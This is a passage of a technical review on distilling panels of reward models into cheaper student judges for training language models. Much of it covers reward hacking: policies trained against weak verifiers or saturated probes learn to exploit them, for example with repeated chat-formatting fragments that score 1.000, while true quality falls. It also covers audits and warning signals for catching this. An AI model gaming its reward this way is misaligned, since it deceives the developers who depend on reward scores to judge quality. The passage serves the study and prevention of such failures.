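Google used weight-averaged reward models to train Gemma 3, a family of open language models released in 2025. This shows that the method is practical for tasks other than summarisation, but not that it works on specialised critics. Ramé and colleagues suggest averaging reward models trained on different datasets, such as labels from different groups of people, and weighting them unequally to suit different users, but they didn't test either idea.

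Their simplified model suggests a risk for such a panel. Suppose an accuracy critic, a helpfulness critic and a safety critic all learn to favour a confident tone, but only the safety critic learns to recognise dangerous instructions. Averaging their scores leaves the danger cue with a third of its influence, while averaging their weights leaves it with a ninth. The confident tone keeps its full influence in both cases. The extra reduction from averaging weights is useful when a cue that only one model learned is probably noise, but on a panel such a cue may be the reason the developer trained that critic.

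If the critics stay very close to their common starting point, the linear approximation applies instead, and averaging their weights amounts to taking the mean of their scores. Answers A and B would then tie at 0.6, as they do under the mean. Critics trained on different qualities probably move further apart than models that differ only in their seed, so a developer would have to test whether the averaged model still responds to a safety problem. The test needs answers that are accurate, helpful and unsafe, because overall accuracy could stay high even if the model no longer penalised them.

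## Does a policy trained against the cheaper model turn out as well?

A student can agree with its panel on almost every test answer and still train a bad policy. This is because training moves the policy towards any answer the student scores highly, including answers that it overrates and may not have been trained on.

Suppose the student and the panel both give 0.6 to 999 of every 1,000 answers the policy writes. The remaining answer has a flaw that the student misses, so the student gives it 1.0 and the panel gives it 0.0. Using the student's scores, best-of-16 would return a flawed answer for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 would return one for 63%.

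In reinforcement learning, the outcome depends on the drift penalty β. The policy with the best balance of reward and drift is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With β = 0.1, training makes flawed answers about 55 times as likely relative to ordinary ones, and they make up 5% of the policy's answers. With β = 0.05, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the share is 75%. At that setting, the student's average score rises from 0.60 to 0.90, while the panel's falls from 0.60 to 0.15. A developer who watched only the student's scores would think training had gone well.

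Results on fixed answers or on selection alone therefore can't show how good a replacement the student is. Weaver tested its student only on selection.

### Training against a small copy of a large reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy optimises against an imperfect reward model. They were studying human feedback, but their method was a form of distillation. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained students with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each student and scored the results with the gold model. A fall in the gold score shows what the policy loses because the student is an imperfect copy of its teacher. However, the teacher was a single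 model rather than a panel, and the students were trained only on which answer it preferred.

The gold score rose and then fell, and simple curves fitted it well. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, the gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the student and the method. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 6 for *n* = 1,000 and 10 for *n* = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000.

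Larger students had smaller values of *b*. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for every size, so *b* accounted for almost all of the difference. The curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), where the gain is *b* times that distance. Suppose *a* = 1. If a larger student lowers *b* from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from *d* = 2.7 to *d* = 4.5 and the best gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79. With *b* = 0.5, the policy is back where it started at *d* = 7.4, and with *b* = 0.4 that happens at 12.2. (These constants are only illustrative.)

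In the worked example of a run with 512,000 answers, a 7-billion-parameter student reduced total compute to 36% of the panel's. A 400-million-parameter student would reduce it to about 11%, but a policy trained against that student would probably peak earlier and lower.

Students of every size also improved with more labels once they had more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they did little better than chance. Making four passes through the same labels didn't improve the gold score over a single pass, but using four times as many labels improved it a lot. A developer with spare compute is probably better off having the panel score more answers than training the student for longer on the same ones.

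The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

Random noise in the student's scores can't explain why quality eventually falls. If the student's score is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of student score brings on average

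$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. With a noise variance a quarter as large as the variance in quality, that is 0.8 points. Progress is slower than it looks, but it never reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike the student's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the student may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

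The drift penalty did not solve the problem in these experiments. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues found that a small penalty prevented overoptimisation when they combined it with an ensemble.

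### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ. If the policy's divergence from its starting point is at most *K*, and the reward model learned from *M* comparisons, the gain in true quality is at most

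$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of labelled answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of *m* random draws is only about σ√(2 ln *m*) above average.

With 100 relevant comparisons, ln(1 + 2*pM*) is 5.3, and letting the policy drift further brings no benefit in this model. With 1,000 comparisons, it is 7.6. Ten times as many labels therefore raise the limit on quality by only about 20%. In best-of-*n*, they raise the useful number of answers from roughly 540 to 5,400.

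The theory assumes that labels for some answers give no information about the quality of others, but real reward models generalise across answers. Even so, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results when Aouad and colleagues trained students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They optimised by best-of-*n* and by reweighting the policy's answers, so their tests don't cover ordinary reinforcement learning.

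A developer distilling a panel has reason to choose the number of labels and the amount of optimisation together, because a student trained on a few thousand answers may be good enough for best-of-16 but still a poor target for a long training run.

### A small judge that trained a better policy

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests a distilled judge in a training run. The teacher, GPT-4o, gave a yes/no verdict on each criterion of a rubric. The students were *probes*, small classifiers that take as input the internal state of a language model with frozen weights. For each criterion, the language model processes the question, the answer and the criterion, and the probe uses the model's final internal state to estimate the probability that GPT-4o would give a yes verdict. The reward is the weighted average of these probabilities.

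A probe keeps the criteria separate, so a developer can see which one an answer failed. It needs a separate reading for each criterion, about 7.5 per answer here. The savings come from using a smaller model and not generating text.

The frozen models contained more information than their written verdicts showed. On science questions, Qwen3-1.7B's written verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's at a macro-F1 of 0.443, while a probe on the same model scored 0.835. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to yes and no verdicts, and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the errors in the written verdicts were undeserved passes, which made up 33.7% of all written verdicts, compared with 6.7% of the probe's. The probe used for training learned from 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts on 500 answers, and those verdicts cost only about $2.43 in total.

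The researchers then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with different judges. GPT-4o scored each trained policy's answers to 100 reserved questions.

| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Trained policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
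| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B model writing verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The 1.7B probe produced the best policy and used much less computation than the 8B model that wrote verdicts. Total judge time fell by a factor of 10.7, from 25.0 hours to 2.3. The training run was only 1.26 times as fast, taking 8 hours 52 minutes instead of 11 hours 12 minutes, because many judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training took as long as before.

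The lead in quality is less certain. The intervals for 0.643 and 0.594 overlap widely, and they account only for the choice of test questions. Each judge was used in only one training run, and another run might have produced a different order. GPT-4o was also used both to label the probe's training data and to grade the final policies. The policy trained with the probe could have scored higher by matching GPT-4o's particular preferences, whereas the 8B model that wrote verdicts was not trained on GPT-4o's labels.

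Two other checks suggest that the policy really did improve. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy 72 times and the untrained one 6 times, with 13 ties and 9 unsure. Accuracy also rose from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, which has correct answers and so doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgments. Neither check included the policy trained with the 8B model's verdicts, so they don't support the probe-trained policy's lead over that one.

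The researchers also didn't train a policy directly on GPT-4o's verdicts, so their results don't show how much the policy lost by training on the probe instead of its teacher, GPT-4o. They do show that a distilled judge can compete with a larger, undistilled one.

### Why the most faithful probes trained worse policies

Among the three larger probes, the higher a probe's agreement, the worse the policy trained against it. The researchers suggest that the larger probes gave rewards so close to the maximum that GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers, had little to learn from. They checked eight groups of four answers for three of the judges at the end of training.

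| Judge | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B model writing verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

This fits Razin and colleagues' theory that even an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives the policy's typical answers nearly the same score. The 8B probe's standard deviation was 1/64 of the 1.7B probe's, so its variance was about 4,100 times smaller. Under their formula, the lower bound on training time would be about 16 times as long with the 8B probe.

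But the usual form of GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If the researchers used that form, a difference of 0.0005 would have influenced the policy as strongly as a difference of 0.1 in a more varied group. Training wouldn't have slowed down, but the policy would have learned from tiny differences in the probe's output that may have had nothing to do with quality.

The measurements also come from the end of training, so the saturation could be a result of overoptimisation rather than the cause of the poor policy. The 8B probe gave its policy's answers an average score of 1.000, while GPT-4o gave them 0.506, a gap of nearly half the scale. The gap was 0.27 for the 1.7B probe and 0.11 for the 8B model writing verdicts. These comparisons are rough, since the two scores come from different questions and may treat penalties differently. One answer from the policy trained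 with the 8B probe repeated fragments of chat formatting and got zero from GPT-4o, which looks more like the result of exploiting a weakness in the probe than of learning too little.

Scores from the start of training could show which explanation is right. If the 8B probe already gave nearly everything 1.000, it was a poor training signal from the beginning. If its scores varied at first, the policy probably learned to produce outputs that the probe scored near 1.000. The study gives no saturation figures for the 4B probe, so it's unclear whether either explanation applies to it, and the 4B policy's lower score could be chance.

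The fixed test also overstated the students' performance. When the researchers added answers from two unfamiliar language models, the 1.7B probe's agreement fell from 0.835 to 0.741. A policy's answers after hundreds of training steps may be at least as unfamiliar.

### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed this process step by step in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using rewards from one verifier. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, then judged the policy's answers against the same rubrics.

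The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria before training. The strong one, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Neither was distilled from the panel, but each filled the role a distilled student would.

To detect exploitation, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

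| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10.3% of all medical criteria. By the end of training, the panel unanimously judged nearly two-thirds of the model's new credits to be wrong. The two percentages have different denominators, but the contrast shows that an average error rate is a poor guide to the errors that will emerge in training. The pattern also held for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size matters little.

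Scores on HealthBench, an outside test, confirmed that quality had suffered. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Each setting had only one run.

In 36% of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted an answer that covered only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted an answer that only gave a related idea or matched the general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might therefore help with any verifier, though the researchers didn't test that.

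### When the panel's own criteria are the problem

A student that copies its panel perfectly can still train a bad policy if the panel's criteria leave something out. For the medical policy trained with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they were not.

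After training, the policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02). The rubrics help explain this, because criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of reward criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while it met slightly fewer of the penalty criteria. Its answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence that the rubrics caused these changes is correlational, because the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with different weights.

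Training with the strong verifier still roughly halved the decline in overall quality on medical questions and reduced it from 1.65 to 0.31 points on science questions. The rest of the decline would remain even with a perfect student, and a developer could reduce it only by changing what the panel judges. A specialised critic for factual errors or unnecessary length could cover some of what these rubrics lacked, provided the problems it finds still lower the panel's combined score.

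### Distilling reward models straight into the policy

A developer can also leave out the student reward model and train the policy on the panel's scores directly. The formula for the best policy makes this possible. Rearranged, it gives the reward that a policy implicitly assigns to an answer, up to a constant for each prompt:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

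Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning, puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When each pair has only one vote, this loss does not limit how far the policy moves. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simplified case that the best solutions include policies that almost never write the preferred answers and put nearly all their probability on answers outside the dataset.

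They instead train the policy to match the gap between a reward model's two scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-r_\pi(x,y_1)+r_\pi(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

If the reward model puts *y₁* ahead by 0.3 and β is 0.1, the loss is zero once the odds of *y₁* against *y₂* have risen by a factor of e³, or about 20. If the odds rise further, the loss pushes them back down. The reward model scores a fixed set of answers once, before training, so even a slow panel could supply the targets.

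Fisch and colleagues also use a family of reward models to guard against errors in the reward model. They want a policy that improves on its starting point even when scored by the member of the family that rates the improvement lowest. In practice, the training loss uses the member that the policy currently matches best and adds a penalty for no longer producing answers that the starting policy would write.

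The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They relabelled the data with a reward model, whose preferences they treated as the true ones, and then picked training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They also trained a family of five reward models on subsets with different length biases. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, contrary to the true preference for longer ones, every distillation method beat DPO, and distilling the family generally worked best. When longer summaries won most of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

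On data without an artificial bias, the benefit was small. On a dataset of helpful answers, the policy distilled from the family beat the DPO policy in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%. A family made from checkpoints of a single reward model's training brought no benefit, so the members need to differ in ways relevant to the likely errors.

The method doesn't transfer directly to a panel of specialised critics. Under the theory, the final policy is the best one for a single member of the family. That is reasonable if every member is a guess at the same true reward, but with a panel the policy could satisfy the accuracy critic and neglect the safety critic. Fisch and colleagues restrict their work to cases where the reward has no known division into parts. A developer could still apply the aggregation rule first and then distil the combined score into the policy.

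The method also differs in aim from taking the minimum score for each answer, because it targets each reward model's average score across the policy's answers. Suppose a policy's safety score averages 0.80 before training. If 5% of its answers after training are dangerous and score 0.0, and the rest score 0.9, the average rises to 0.855. The method would count this as an improvement, whereas the minimum rule would give each dangerous answer a reward of zero.

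Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4's preferences used as a proxy for true quality. Smaller policies relied more on simple features such as length. Because Fisch and colleagues' policy learns only from a fixed set of answers, the panel never scores the new kinds of answer the policy starts to write.

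### Having the panel score fresh answers

The obvious remedy for unfamiliar answers is to have the panel score some of them and retrain the student. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a-b\ln d) + b\,d\ln k$$

The last term, the benefit of relabelling, grows with the logarithm of *k*, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. In the earlier example with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.4 and *d* = 4.5, a second round would raise the gain from 1.79 to about 3.0.

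That estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues didn't run the experiment, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. Relabelling doesn't change *a*, so it wouldn't remove the loss from ordinary noise in the student's scores.

The cost also limits the number of rounds, since five would use up almost all of the savings in the worked break-even example. Using ensemble disagreement to choose which answers to label may not reduce the number of labels needed, since Gleave and Irving found it no better than random selection.

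### Auditing the student during training

Checking the student takes much less compute than retraining it. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel judge answers to 300 prompts every 25 steps. In the worked example, the same schedule would require 20 audits covering 6,000 answers in total, or 1.2% of the answers the panel would score if it judged the whole run. The developer would compare the panel's and the student's average scores on the policy's current answers, and stop or relabel when the student's average rises but the panel's doesn't.

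An audit of this size can detect a general drift. If the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across answers, the average gap over 300 answers has a standard error of about 0.012. Rare failures are harder to catch. If one answer in 100 is dangerous, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one 95% of the time, but if it's one in 1,000, the sample will contain none 74% of the time. Adding the answers that the student scored highest should help, because training favours answers that the student overrates.

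The developer should also record the spread of the student's scores within each group of answers. This takes no panel calls, and it would have exposed the 8B probe's saturation during the run. The developer still needs the panel to tell whether the scores are high because the answers are good.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that uses no judge at all. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. The *self-internalisation gap* is the average difference in log-probability per token:

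$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\ln p(\text{token}\mid\text{prompt}) - \ln p(\text{token}\mid\text{prompt and rubric})\big]$$

A gap close to zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The weak verifier's score kept rising until the end of the run or nearly the end, so it didn't show when to stop. Measuring the gap requires written criteria, so it can't be used with a panel whose critics learned their standards from training data. The gap also can't reveal flaws in the rubric, because it measures only how far the policy has learned it.

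### Training one policy per critic

Another way to avoid a combined student is to train a separate policy for each critic and merge the policies afterwards. In theory, the merge is exact for a weighted mean. If policy *i* is the best one for critic *i*, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to one, then

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

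which is the best policy for the weighted mean of the critics' scores.

In the running example, suppose the starting policy writes answers A and B equally often and β is 0.3. The policies trained for accuracy and for helpfulness each write the dangerous answer A 73% of the time, and the one trained for safety writes it 12% of the time. With equal weights, the merged policy writes A half the time, the same as a policy trained on the mean. Doubling the safety weight lowers this to 38%. The developer can change the weights without retraining the policies, but no choice of weights reproduces the minimum rule.

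Merging policies doesn't reduce the number of answers each critic has to score. If each of five policies needs a run of 512,000 answers, each critic scores as many answers as it would in one run with the full panel, and the developer has to train five policies instead of one. Merging makes more sense when the developer expects to change the weights often or already has the specialised policies.

Real policies only approximate the formula. It applies to the probabilities of whole answers, but language models write one token at a time, and running every policy for each token would multiply the computation needed. A developer would therefore have to average the policies' weights or distil the policies into one network, perhaps with the on-policy method that Su and colleagues used for their judges. Either approach can lose part of what the specialised policies learned. The original critics should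 then score the merged policy's answers, as they would for a policy trained on a distilled reward model.
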